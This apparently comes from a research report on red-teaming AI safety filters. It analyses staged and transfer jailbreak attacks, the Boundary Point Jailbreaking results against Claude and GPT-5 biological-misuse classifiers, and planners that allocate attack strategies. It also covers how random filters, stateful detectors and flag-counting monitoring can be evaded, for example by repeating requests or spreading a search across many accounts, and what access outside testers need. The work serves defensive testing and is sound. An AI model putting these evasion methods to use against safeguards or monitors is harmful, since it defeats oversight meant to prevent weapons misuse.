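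Suppose, for illustration, that one candidate text in 1,000 gets past the input filter and, independently, one in 1,000 gets the answer past the output filter. An attacker who learns only that a request failed needs about a million attempts on average to find a pair of texts that gets past both. An attacker who can see which filter blocked the request can find a text for the input filter in about 1,000 attempts, keep it, and find one for the output filter in about 1,000 more.

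In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) used this approach on a pipeline they had built themselves. The model was Qwen3-14B, and both filters were copies of the smaller Gemma 2 model, with instructions and examples telling them what to block. The filters were strict enough to refuse 15% of harmless requests, which is more than most products could tolerate.

PAP, which rewrites a request using persuasion techniques, was the most effective ready-made attack tested. With 40 rewrites of each request, it succeeded on none of the requests in ClearHarm, which are all unambiguously dangerous. The staged attack succeeded on 71%. It used PAP against the model and a separate search against each filter, with only one-bit feedback from the filters and knowledge of which component had blocked each request.

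They also built an attack on a substitute pipeline, whose filters used a different model and simpler instructions. It succeeded on 33% of the requests when they used it against the original pipeline.

| | Staged attack on the target | Attack built on a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback during the search | Which of the target's components blocked each request | The substitute filters' scores |
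| Computing time (H100 graphics processor) | 507 hours | 15 hours |
| Rewrites of each request in the final attack | 40 | 40 |
| Requests on which the attack succeeded | 71% | 33% |

Both success rates are somewhat optimistic. The 71% comes from the best of four versions that McKenzie and colleagues ran against the whole pipeline. For the 33%, they saved time by checking candidate texts against the target's individual components, which an outsider usually couldn't do. An outsider could instead try different combinations on the whole pipeline, but this would take more queries. The substitute attack would also fail against an output filter that checks an answer while the model is still generating it.

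An attacker who identified the target's filter with AP-Test could build the substitute from the same open model, which would probably make the attack transfer better. McKenzie and colleagues therefore advise companies not to release their filters or closely related models.

The researchers also advise companies to make all refusals look alike, and to run every component even after one has blocked the request, so that response times don't reveal which one did. They found weaknesses in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking components separately, so this advice applies to real products. Hiding the source of a refusal wouldn't stop the substitute attack, but it would remove the feedback the stronger attack depends on. A company that does this should still tell its own testers which component blocked each request.

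### Detectors that use the query history

A staged search sends so many similar requests that an operator who keeps a record of queries might notice. McKenzie and colleagues scored each candidate text for the input filter on 16 requests at a time, over 1,024 steps and 20 separate runs. That comes to at least 320,000 queries before the search reaches the output filter.

A stateful detector looks for this kind of pattern by storing recent queries and flagging any new query that is too similar to one of them, as Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues describe in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023). *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed this defence against attackers who can only query a model. Earlier defences had judged each input separately, while its detector tries to identify the process of building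 an attack.

But ordinary users also send similar queries, for example when they reword a question that the chatbot misunderstood. A looser definition of "similar" flags more attackers but also more of these users. Hooda and colleagues derive upper limits on the detection rate for a general class of these detectors, and analyse how the trade-off affects an attacker's search. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) had concluded that the existing designs were not yet secure. This research dealt with adversarial examples, so it is only indirect evidence about chatbots.

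A stateful detector can look like a random safeguard because the same request may pass at first and fail later. Repeating the request to check for randomness makes the two harder to tell apart, since the detector is designed to detect repetition. Sending the request once from each of several new accounts avoids this problem. If the system combines a fixed filter with a stateful detector that tracks each account separately, the first answer should be the same on every account, and answers should change only after repeated use.

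The substitute attack is much harder to detect from query history, because it sends the target only 40 rewrites of each request. This kind of detection therefore works best with uniform refusals, which force an attacker without a good substitute to send more queries.

### Dividing attempts among strategies

When testers have few attempts, trying several kinds of attack and seeing which work may be better than trying to learn about the safeguard directly. Horal, Pina and colleagues (*RedTWIZ*, 2025) did this in the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, in which teams attacked coding assistants that other teams had defended. In the second tournament, Horal's team had 200 scored conversations with each of five anonymous defenders, to divide among seven attack strategies.

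A planner chose the strategy for each conversation, using results from an earlier probing stage. It picked the strategy with the highest value of

success rate so far + *c*√(ln *n* / *nᵢ*),

where *n* is the total number of attempts, *nᵢ* is the number that used this strategy, and *c* sets how much the planner explores. The second term is a bonus for strategies that the planner has rarely tried.

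One strategy, Red-DAT, uses a small trained network to steer an attacking language model through a conversation. In another, the attacker asks the defender to translate malicious code into Python. The table compares the two strategies.

| | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 | Defender 4 | Defender 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-DAT, attempts | 0 | 49 | 0 | 48 | 12 |
| Red-DAT, success rate | unknown | 28.5% | unknown | 66.7% | 8.3% |
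| Code translation, attempts | 69 | 74 | 127 | 73 | 45 |
| Code translation, success rate | 43.5% | 16.2% | 63% | 76.7% | 20% |
| All strategies, success rate | 30% | 23.5% | 47.5% | 66% | 15.5% |

Horal and colleagues say the planner left Red-DAT out against some defenders because of poor early results. They see Red-DAT's 66.7% against Defender 4 as a sign that the planner could match strategies to weaknesses. But Defender 4 was weak against almost every strategy, and 66.7% was only about average against it. The planner may have been right to drop Red-DAT against Defenders 1 and 3, but the tournament gives no way to check.

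Early results can easily mislead a planner. If a strategy works a quarter of the time and the planner tries it eight times, the chance that all eight attempts fail is 10%. Suppose instead that the operator draws one of two filters at random for each attempt, and the strategy works a quarter of the time against one and never against the other. Its overall success rate is then 12.5%, and the chance of eight straight failures rises to 34%.

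The planner's choices also depend on how it measures success. The tournament counted an attack as successful if either an automatic code scanner or human annotators accepted it. Against Defender 4, the annotators accepted 31.3% of the Red-DAT attacks, more than for any other strategy, and only 9.6% of the code-translation attacks. Against Defender 1, they accepted none of the 200 attacks, so every success came from the scanner. Red-DAT might have done better with the annotators, but the planner never used it against Defender 1.

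A planner that scores well may explore few strategies. Horal and colleagues compared planners on ordinary models, giving each planner 200 attempts after a first stage that divided another 200 equally. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a planner called Thompson sampling used a single strategy for 198 of its 200 attempts and succeeded 70.5% of the time. The planner they chose for the tournament succeeded 65.5% of the time, but it found 31 successful attacks with two strategies that Thompson sampling had almost stopped using. The tournament planner may well be more useful to a developer who wants to repair as many weaknesses as possible.

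### How long a thorough search takes

A theorem published in October 2026 makes the cost of dropping a strategy more precise. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, consider a system with *N* weaknesses that a developer tests and repairs in rounds. They assume that

- each unrepaired weakness has at least a probability *e* of being found in every round, whatever has happened before;
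- the developer repairs a weakness before the next round once someone finds it; and
- later changes never undo a repair.

A given weakness then survives *t* rounds with probability at most (1 − *e*)^*t*. The probability that at least one of the *N* survives is no more than the sum of these probabilities, *N*(1 − *e*)^*t*, which is at most *N* exp(−*et*). To make this no larger than a chosen risk *d*, it is enough to run

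*t* = ln(*N*/*d*) / *e*

rounds, rounded up. With *d* = 0.05, so that the developer has repaired everything with probability at least 95%, the formula gives:

| Weaknesses (*N*) | Minimum chance of discovery per round (*e*) | Rounds that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 991 |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 1,981 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 99,035 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 1,682 |

The number of rounds grows by only about 70% when there are a thousand times as many weaknesses, but it doubles when *e* is halved. The weakness that is hardest to find determines *e*. If only Red-DAT can find a certain weakness and the planner stops using Red-DAT, *e* is zero and the guarantee no longer holds, even if the other strategies work well.

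Using a strategy less and less often can have the same effect. Majumdar and Chavan show that a weakness is certain to be found eventually if the sum of its chances of discovery in each round grows without limit. They warn that an organisation may have a suitable method but use it too rarely to meet this condition. For example, suppose only one strategy can find a weakness, it succeeds one time in ten, and the planner uses it in round *t* with probability 1/*t*². The chances add up to only about 0.16, and the weakness has an 84% chance of never being found. A simple precaution is to reserve a fixed share of attempts for every strategy.

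The assumption that repairs last may not hold for language models, because further training can weaken earlier protection. New features also create new weaknesses. Majumdar and Chavan show that if the set of possible attacks keeps growing, the developer may eventually repair each weakness but always have some unrepaired. On the other hand, one repair may block a whole family of related attacks, which speeds up the search because finding any one of them is enough.

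The theorem doesn't deal specifically with random safeguards, but we can use it to estimate how they affect testing. Suppose that each weakness exists in only one of two filters, and that an attempt that reaches that filter has a 0.01 probability of finding the weakness. If the operator chooses between the filters by coin toss, *e* falls to 0.005, and an outside tester who makes one attempt per round needs 1,981 rounds instead of 991. A tester inside the company could send every attempt to both filters and finish in 991 rounds, but would need 1,982 queries, about as many as the outside tester.

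Inside access matters much more if the operator rarely uses one of the filters. If that filter handles 1% of requests, *e* falls to 0.0001 for the outsider, who needs 99,035 rounds, while the insider still needs only 1,982 queries. Weaknesses in the rare filter are less useful to an attacker because only one attempt in 100 reaches it on average. But if the system picks a filter afresh for each request, an attacker who can keep resending an attack that beats the rare filter can expect to get it through eventually.

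## Filters against biological misuse on Claude and GPT-5

Anthropic and OpenAI both run filters to stop Claude and GPT-5 from helping anyone build a biological weapon. AI companies guard against this more heavily than against most other misuse. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that jailbreaking a model takes about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Outsiders can't download these filters or see their scores, so they normally get only one-bit feedback.

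### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic trains from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules for what to allow and what to block. One rule might allow explanations of high-school chemistry, while another blocks help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model uses the rules to write many example requests and answers, some translated or rewritten as jailbreaks, and Anthropic trains the filters on these. One filter checks the user's input, and another checks the model's answer as it appears and can cut it off partway.

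The filters are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, strategies that get detailed answers to nearly every harmful question in a field. Sharma and colleagues consider these especially dangerous because building a weapon takes many steps, and a novice can't tell which answers are wrong.

The 405 people invited to attack a prototype were offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody found one that made the model answer all ten test questions in even half the detail of an unguarded model. One report seemed to succeed, but only because a software error let through up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had flagged the answer. Testing the filters in isolation would have missed that error. The prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

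An improved version cut the success rate of a set of machine-written jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It used 23.7% more compute and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. But this was a fixed set of attacks, so in February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack the system for a week. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody had answers to all eight after five days, but four people did by the end. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak and that another was a borderline case.

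The participants had some advantages over a real attacker. They got feedback from an automated grader on whether an answer was detailed enough to count. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week. In normal use, it could investigate users who repeatedly set off the filters and update the filters in response, so the demonstration tested only the filters, not this monitoring.

### A cheaper cascade

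The first output filter read each answer without the question, so some attackers got the model to write answers that looked harmless out of context. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced it with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. The exchange classifier was more robust, but it cost 50% more to run.

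They then reduced the computation with a cascade, in which a lightweight filter screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a better filter. In the final version, the first filter is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that Claude already computes as it writes. The probe passed about 5.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic to the second filter, and the system then combined the two filters' scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests.

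Cunningham and colleagues paid outside red-teamers to attack each design. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gave.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Computing cost (first system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 100 |
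| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 27.8 |
| Cascade with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

Red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system, and no attack got answers as good as an undefended model's on all eight questions. The saving in computation is clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain because red-teamers found so few vulnerabilities. If the final system had been as weak as the first, we would expect 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. If it had been as weak as the two-stage cascade, that chance would be about 48%.

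A paid contest can also miss attacks that specialists find. No participant found a jailbreak that got past the two-stage cascade and matched an undefended model on every question. But Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the contest found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Boundary Point Jailbreaking

In February 2026, UK AISI published *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, which describes an automated attack that needs only one-bit feedback. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) had used it in November 2025 against the filters on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The attack searches for text that stops the filter from flagging a harmful question placed after it. It doesn't start from a library of known jailbreaks.

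| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard attacked | Constitutional Classifiers | Input classifier |
| Feedback per query | Flagged or not | Flagged or not |
| Queries | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Cost of queries | $330 | $210 |
| Average answer score before | 0% | 0% |
| Average answer score after | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Best of 50 tries per question, averaged | 39.9% | 94.3% |

The scores measure how many specific technical details the answers contained. With further prompting, Claude's average rose to 68% and its best-of-50 score to 80.4%. These averages exclude empty responses, such as those the filter blocked, so an attacker's average over all attempts would be lower. Davies and colleagues used different questions for the two models, so the scores don't show which company's filter was stronger.

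The attack worked on questions that the search had never used, which makes it a universal jailbreak. Davies and colleagues also tried a simpler search that used random text, in the style of Best-of-N jailbreaking. It never beat a basic filter they had made by prompting a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, while the new attack did so in about 25,000 to 30,000 queries.

UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* contrasts the result with the 3,700 hours in which human participants found only one universal jailbreak. The comparison is only suggestive, because those participants attacked an earlier version of the filters with questions about chemical weapons. The paper's attack predates the trial of the probe-based cascade on real traffic, so it probably faced an older design.

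The result has other limits. The search targeted only the filter, and Davies and colleagues got past the model's own refusals with a simple jailbreak that people had already found. They also assumed that the filter was deterministic. The companies had exempted the researchers' accounts from bans, whereas ordinary accounts would probably have lost access after so many flags.

The $330 and $210 cover only the queries. Developing the attack took months, and UK AISI says a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with help. That much work is a real obstacle for an amateur but a much smaller one for a well-funded group.

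### Later Claude models

Jailbreaks can make a model's answers less accurate, which would help a defender. Cunningham and colleagues found that two attacks on Claude Opus 4 lowered its accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues found that this loss shrinks as models improve. Across 28 jailbreaks, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy on science questions, while Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when allowed to reason at length.

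Boundary Point Jailbreaking was the most effective of the attacks. On Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, it got 92% to 100% of harmful biology requests past the latest deployed classifier and lowered the models' accuracy by less than 5%. The next best attack got 84% past the classifier on two of the three models and lowered accuracy by 10% to 14%.

With only 25 harmful requests, even a perfect result is consistent with a true rate as low as about 89%. Zhu and colleagues also measured the loss of accuracy on harmless questions and assumed it would be the same on harmful ones. The result is still strong evidence that the classifier remained vulnerable three months after the attack became public, although UK AISI had reported that both companies had developed measures against it. The test did not cover any monitoring that might have caught the search.

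Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with an extra classifier that covers biology much more broadly, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). When the classifier flags a request in the Claude apps, a less capable Opus model answers instead. At launch this happened to almost every biology question. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a retrained classifier reduced these fallbacks by about 85% in August.

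Falling back to another model serves ordinary users better than a refusal, but it still reveals whether the filter flagged the request. The apps show which model answered, and developers who connect to Fable 5 directly get a category for each refusal. An attacker therefore learns at least one bit from every request.

### Serving one of two filters at random

Anthropic reproduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking and shared some findings, which Davies and colleagues include in an appendix. Filters based on probes may resist the attack better than filters that read text, and training a filter on successful attack texts may help it recognise new ones. Randomly serving one of two similarly trained classifiers may also improve robustness, even though the attack can beat each one alone. Anthropic called the analysis preliminary, and the appendix gives no figures.

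One possible reason is that text that gets past both filters is rarer than text that gets past at least one. As with random ensembles of image classifiers, mixing filters helps only to the extent that their weaknesses differ, and similar training should make those weaknesses overlap. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, two text-reading classifiers made more similar errors than a classifier and a probe did, so a more varied pair might work better.

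Another possible reason is that the random draw makes it harder for the attacker to measure progress. An attacker improves a text by changing it slightly and checking whether the new version gets through more often. Let the two versions' pass rates be *p*₁ and *p*₂. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, the attacker needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

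queries for each version. For pass rates of 50% and 55%, this is 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560. A deterministic filter, by contrast, settles whether a particular text passes in a single query.

An attacker who wants a universal jailbreak has to try each version of it on many questions, even when the filter is deterministic. But Davies and colleagues prove that comparing two versions on the same questions is more precise than using different questions for each, if the versions tend to pass and fail on the same ones. Random serving can remove this advantage.

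As a made-up example, suppose the old version gets every question past filter A and none past filter B, and the new version also gets one question in ten past B. If the system always uses B, a single success shows that the new version is better, and 16 questions give the attacker an 81% chance of seeing one. If the system picks A or B by coin toss for each request, the pass rates are 50% for the old version and 55% for the new one. The old version now passes half the time on every question, so using the same questions for both no longer helps. The attacker needs about 1,560 queries for each version to detect the same improvement.

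That figure applies to an attacker who simply compares pass rates. An attacker who knows there are two deterministic filters could instead resend each text up to eight times. A text that beats only one filter has a 1 in 256 chance of getting through all eight times. Testing 16 questions this way would take at most 128 queries per version, with about a 6% risk of a false alarm. The benefit of the noise therefore depends on the attacker not knowing the design, or on more varied randomness. If the operator drew from many filters, or added fresh noise to the blocking threshold, a text's pass rate could take almost any value, and a few repeats would reveal much less.

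The operator would also have to make a new random draw for each request. If it made only one draw per account, the attacker could avoid this noise by searching within a single account.

Random serving does little against someone who already has an attack on one of the filters. A text that always beats A and never beats B gets through on at least one of three tries 87.5% of the time. Running both filters on every request and blocking it if either one flags it would stop that text every time, but it doubles the cost of filtering. It could also double the number of harmless requests that the system blocks, from 0.05% to as much as 0.1% if each filter wrongly blocks 0.05%. An operator that can accept these drawbacks should probably run both, unless slowing the attacker's search turns out to be worth more than blocking with certainty.

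### Counting flags across many requests

Slowing the search is worth little if queries are the attacker's only expense. If randomness made the attack on Claude ten times as long, the queries would cost $3,300 instead of $330. But a longer search also triggers more flags, which could matter much more than the added expense.

Suppose that the filter flagged half of the 660,000 queries and that Anthropic closed an account after 50 flags. The attacker would need 6,600 accounts, or 66,000 for a search ten times as long. Both assumptions are invented, but they show why randomness and monitoring might reinforce each other. Randomness makes the attacker send more queries, which leads to more flags and more closed accounts.

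The effect again depends on how the attacker responds. In the example with filters A and B, an attacker who compares pass rates would set off about 1,500 flags. One who resends each text and stops at the first block would set off only about 30, roughly as many as against B alone, but a stateful detector could pick up the repeated texts.

Davies and colleagues recommend batch-level monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many requests. Anthropic already does some checking after the fact. It said in a 2025 document that it uses more powerful offline classifiers to identify jailbreaks and attempted jailbreaks. An offline classifier can take more time and compute than one that has to act before the user sees an answer, and it gives the attacker no immediate feedback.

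Counting flags per account won't stop someone who can open thousands of accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) considers an attacker who splits a harmful hacking task among many accounts, so that each request looks harmless by itself and the defender has to connect requests from different accounts. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tested a monitor that looks for clusters of harmful requests in separate conversations, and found that splitting a task into parts could still often get past it.

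The search for a Boundary Point jailbreak should be easier to spot than a divided task, because the filter flags so many of the requests. After the search, the finished text gets through on most attempts and sets off few flags, and someone could use it from an account that took no part in the search. The operator therefore has its best opportunity to stop the attack during the search, when it needs to respond to the flags by closing the accounts or changing the filter.

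Flags are also more useful when ordinary users rarely trigger them. If a filter flags 0.05% of traffic, a typical user would average one flag per 2,000 requests, so an account with dozens would stand out. Fable 5's first biology classifier blocked nearly every question in the field, so a medical student could have triggered dozens of flags in an afternoon. The August update should help monitoring as well as users, since fewer of the remaining flags come from harmless questions. Professional biologists will still trigger many flags, so an automatic ban after a fixed number would lock some of them out.

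Filters and monitoring can't protect traffic that doesn't go through them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's biological filters did not run between May 2025 and April 2026 on its human-feedback platforms, which about 50,000 people could access. A red-teamer who attacked only the public product could not have found this gap.

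### An experiment on randomness and monitoring

Nobody has published a test of whether random filters and monitoring work better together. A researcher could run one with two filters, A and B, that are each vulnerable to the same automated search. The search would face five systems:

- A on every request
- B on every request
- A or B, drawn afresh for each request
- A or B, drawn once for each account
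- Both on every request, blocking if either one objects

Each system would run once with no penalty for flags and once with a rule that closes an account after a set number of flags. Every attacker would get the same number of queries and accounts. If randomness and monitoring reinforce each other, making a new random choice of filter for each request should reduce the attacker's success more when flags close accounts than when they don't. If the benefit comes mainly from how few texts beat both filters, the system that always runs both should do at least as well as the random ones, whether or not flags close accounts.

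The attackers should know the design, in line with Kerckhoffs's principle, and at least one should adapt to the randomness by repeating requests. Otherwise a good result might only show that the original search was written for deterministic filters. The researcher would also need to record how often each system blocks harmless requests, and how often the final attack works on one try and on several.

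A single search can succeed or fail by luck, so each combination needs several independent runs. Telling an 80% success rate from a 40% one takes about 20 runs per combination, by the same sample-size formula, so ten combinations would need 200 runs. The basic GPT-4.1-nano filter took about 30,000 queries per run. At that rate, the total would be 6 million queries, and the random systems would probably need more.

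Outside researchers could do this with open filters, but only a company can test its own filters and monitoring on realistic traffic. Anthropic already has much of what it would need. In October 2026, it reported building an automated red-teaming system and comparing it with its paid contests, using the same eight questions and three generations of its biological classifiers.

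## What access outside testers have had, and what they need

Outsiders can test a company's real filters and monitoring thoroughly only if the company gives them access. In the best-documented case, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems under voluntary agreements. Both companies published accounts of the work on 12 September 2025.

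### The 2025 tests by CAISI and UK AISI

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI and UK AISI attacked several versions of the company's Constitutional Classifiers, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that CAISI looked for ways to hijack ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and that from May 2025 UK AISI tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5.

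| What the testers received | Anthropic, to both institutes | OpenAI, to UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards before release | Prototypes | Prototypes |
| Models with protections removed | Completely unprotected versions | Versions without certain guardrails |
| Partly protected systems | Several levels of protection | Chosen safeguards switched off |
| A view inside the filters | Classifier scores | The written reasoning of the monitoring models |
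| Documents | Architecture, known vulnerabilities, detailed content rules | Safeguard design, rules on biological misuse |
| Exemption from bans | Not mentioned | Yes |

Neither company says which access exposed every flaw, but some links are fairly clear. UK AISI tested OpenAI's whole product as well as its parts, and found settings that let harmful text enter or leave without triggering moderation. A tester who had access only to the filter would have missed these flaws, because the filter never received the text.

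Knowledge of the design probably mattered most for the attacks on Anthropic's classifiers. The institutes found universal jailbreaks that disguised harmful text in ways tailored to those defences. One of these led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of just patching the flaw. The testers also built an automated system that gradually turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic doesn't say whether that system used the classifier scores, but scores are especially useful for this kind of search.

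CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent shows the danger of rating each flaw separately. Early access helped its team understand how the system was built, and the team then found two security vulnerabilities in the released product. At first these seemed useless to an attacker because of other protections, but CAISI bypassed those protections by combining the vulnerabilities with a prompt injection. The attack worked about half the time and could have given an attacker control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

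These accounts are weaker evidence about the value of access itself. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) agrees in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that its evaluations benefited from non-public tools and details of the safeguards. But nobody gave a second, equally skilled team the same amount of time without that access. OpenAI says it received more than a dozen vulnerability reports from UK AISI, and we don't know how many of them an ordinary user could have written.

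Neither company's account mentions random safeguards. Several of the same kinds of access would help outside testers examine them, but testers would also need some that neither company lists.

### What each kind of access can establish

| Access | What a tester can conclude | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | How often a given attack works on the accounts tested | Whether a failure came from a strong safeguard or an unlucky draw |
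| Scores | Whether a change to an attack helps while the filter still blocks it | Which other versions of the filter exist |
| Each component separately | Which component stops an attack, and how weak each one is alone | Whether the attack gets through the whole system |
| Control of the random seed | Whether an attack fails because of the randomness or because it never worked | How often each draw occurs in normal use |
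| The list of variants and their probabilities | An attack's average success over the mixture, if the tester can run each variant | Its success over several attempts |
| Redraw frequency | Whether an attacker should repeat one attack or switch between several | Which variants the system draws from |
| Weights | Whether a gradient-based search finds text that beats many variants at once | Which settings the operator uses |
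| Exemption from bans | How far a long search can get | Whether bans would have stopped a real attacker first |

A tester who can only query the system can still put an upper limit on how often an attack succeeds. If an attack fails 300 times in a row, the tester can be 95% confident that it succeeds less than 1% of the time. But this applies only to that attack, and only if the attempts were independent.

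Suppose the operator draws a filter once per account, and 5% of accounts get a weak one. A tester with ten accounts has a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of never getting the weak filter, however many requests they send. They would need 59 accounts for a 95% chance of getting it at least once. A tester who knows how often the filter is redrawn would know to open more accounts, and one who can choose the variant needs only one account.

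Special accounts can create the same problem. OpenAI made custom configurations for UK AISI, which is useful for studying one part of a system. If a company that randomises its safeguards did this, the custom version might always use the same filter, and the tester would learn nothing about the others. Some of the tests are therefore worth repeating on ordinary accounts that the company doesn't know belong to the tester.

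Scores need a more careful definition when the filter is random. Imagine a filter that adds normally distributed noise to its score for every request and blocks the request if the total is above a threshold. The tester wants to know which of two versions of an attack has the lower average score. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the averages differ by δ, then a tester who sees the noisy scores needs about

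*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

queries for each version, by the same standard of evidence as in the earlier comparison of pass rates. A tester with one-bit feedback has to compare the pass rates themselves.

| Pass rates of the two versions | Difference in average score (δ) | Queries per version, one-bit feedback | Queries per version, noisy scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 55% | 0.126σ | 1,560 | 990 |
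| 0.1% and 0.2% | 0.212σ | 23,500 | 350 |

Seeing the scores reduces the number of queries a tester needs by only about a third when about half the requests get through, but by more than 98% when the filter blocks nearly everything, as it usually does at the start of a search. If the company instead shows the score before adding the noise, one query for each version is enough. A tester who asks for "classifier scores" should therefore specify whether they want the scores from before or after the noise is added.

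A tester who controls the random seed can fix the randomness before testing, as with noisy image classifiers. If the system picks among a few filters, a tester who can select each filter can do the same.

### The worst case and the likely case

A company might ask how well the best possible attack would do, or what a real outsider is likely to achieve. Testers need different access to answer each question.

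A tester looking for the worst case needs as much access as possible. With a random safeguard, this normally means access to everything except the outcome of the next draw. If that outcome might leak, the tester should also try attacks that use it. If a tester with this access finds no successful attack, that is stronger evidence that the safeguard works than the same result from a tester who had to guess at the design.

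To estimate what an outsider could do, a company needs testers with ordinary accounts, normal limits on queries and a real risk of being banned. OpenAI acknowledges that UK AISI had advantages that attackers lack, including access to the monitors' reasoning and to details of the safeguards, and an exemption from bans. It says some of the failures would be much harder to find without these advantages.

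Inside knowledge can help someone find an attack, but using the attack may require no special access. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak can post it online for others to copy. The advantage of inside knowledge can also be smaller than it seems. Against MELON, it raised the search's success rate only from 76% to 95%. Boundary Point Jailbreaking needed only one-bit feedback, though it got that feedback through accounts exempt from bans.

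An exempt tester can still help estimate the likely case by recording every flag. According to OpenAI, UK AISI concluded that by the end of the most intensive testing, developing universal attacks on the full system required sophisticated techniques and triggered many flags. UK AISI therefore thought that monitoring would probably catch someone developing one.

The number of flags only roughly indicates how many accounts a real attacker would lose. An attacker who fears a ban would choose requests more carefully and might set off fewer flags. But the exempt tester may have used scores or documents to shorten the search, so an outsider might need many more attempts. It would be better to give a second team ordinary accounts and not show them the first team's results. The company could then try the first team's finished attacks from fresh accounts to see whether they work for someone who took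 no part in the search.

### Is black-box access enough?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the main academic argument for deeper access. An audit here is a structured evaluation meant to identify a system's risks and make the system more transparent. As far as the public knew at the time, outside audits of the leading models had mostly used black-box access.

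Casper and colleagues argue that a tester who only sends queries can cover only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so the results depend heavily on which ones the tester thought of. The tester also can't study an input or output filter separately from the rest of the system. A developer who knows the test questions can change the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

White-box access allows stronger searches. Many black-box attacks are indirect versions of white-box ones. For example, an attacker may use thousands of queries to estimate a gradient that someone with the weights could compute directly. A tester with the weights can also alter the model's internal representations, and if the model withstands this, there is more reason to trust it against ordinary inputs. The tester can also train the model further to see whether a harmful ability that seemed to be gone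 comes back.

Casper and colleagues add a category they call outside-the-box access, which covers information such as source code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the results of internal tests. This category matters most for a random safeguard, because a tester with the weights of every filter still would not know how often the operator uses each one or when it makes a new random choice. The tester could learn both from a page of documentation.

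The case for giving testers access to weights is also somewhat weaker for language models than for image classifiers. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box attacks, and that people write some of the most effective ones. They still want white-box tests because these find different kinds of failure, such as those triggered by strings of apparent gibberish that a person would be very unlikely to think of.

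#### Leaks and trade secrets

Companies worry that testers will leak their models or methods. Casper and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the risk. A company can let testers run white-box tools remotely without copying the weights, or have them develop a test on a mock model and then run it on the real one. It can also host them in a secure room on its premises, much as nuclear inspectors visit plants. Contracts and professional rules can set penalties for leaks, as they do in financial auditing.

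These measures have gaps. Casper and colleagues note that some harmless-looking outputs could let a tester reconstruct the weights, and that designing a remote system that is flexible, thorough and secure is an open research problem. They also point out that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly try to hire each other's researchers.

The concern persisted in October 2026, when Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI feared evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

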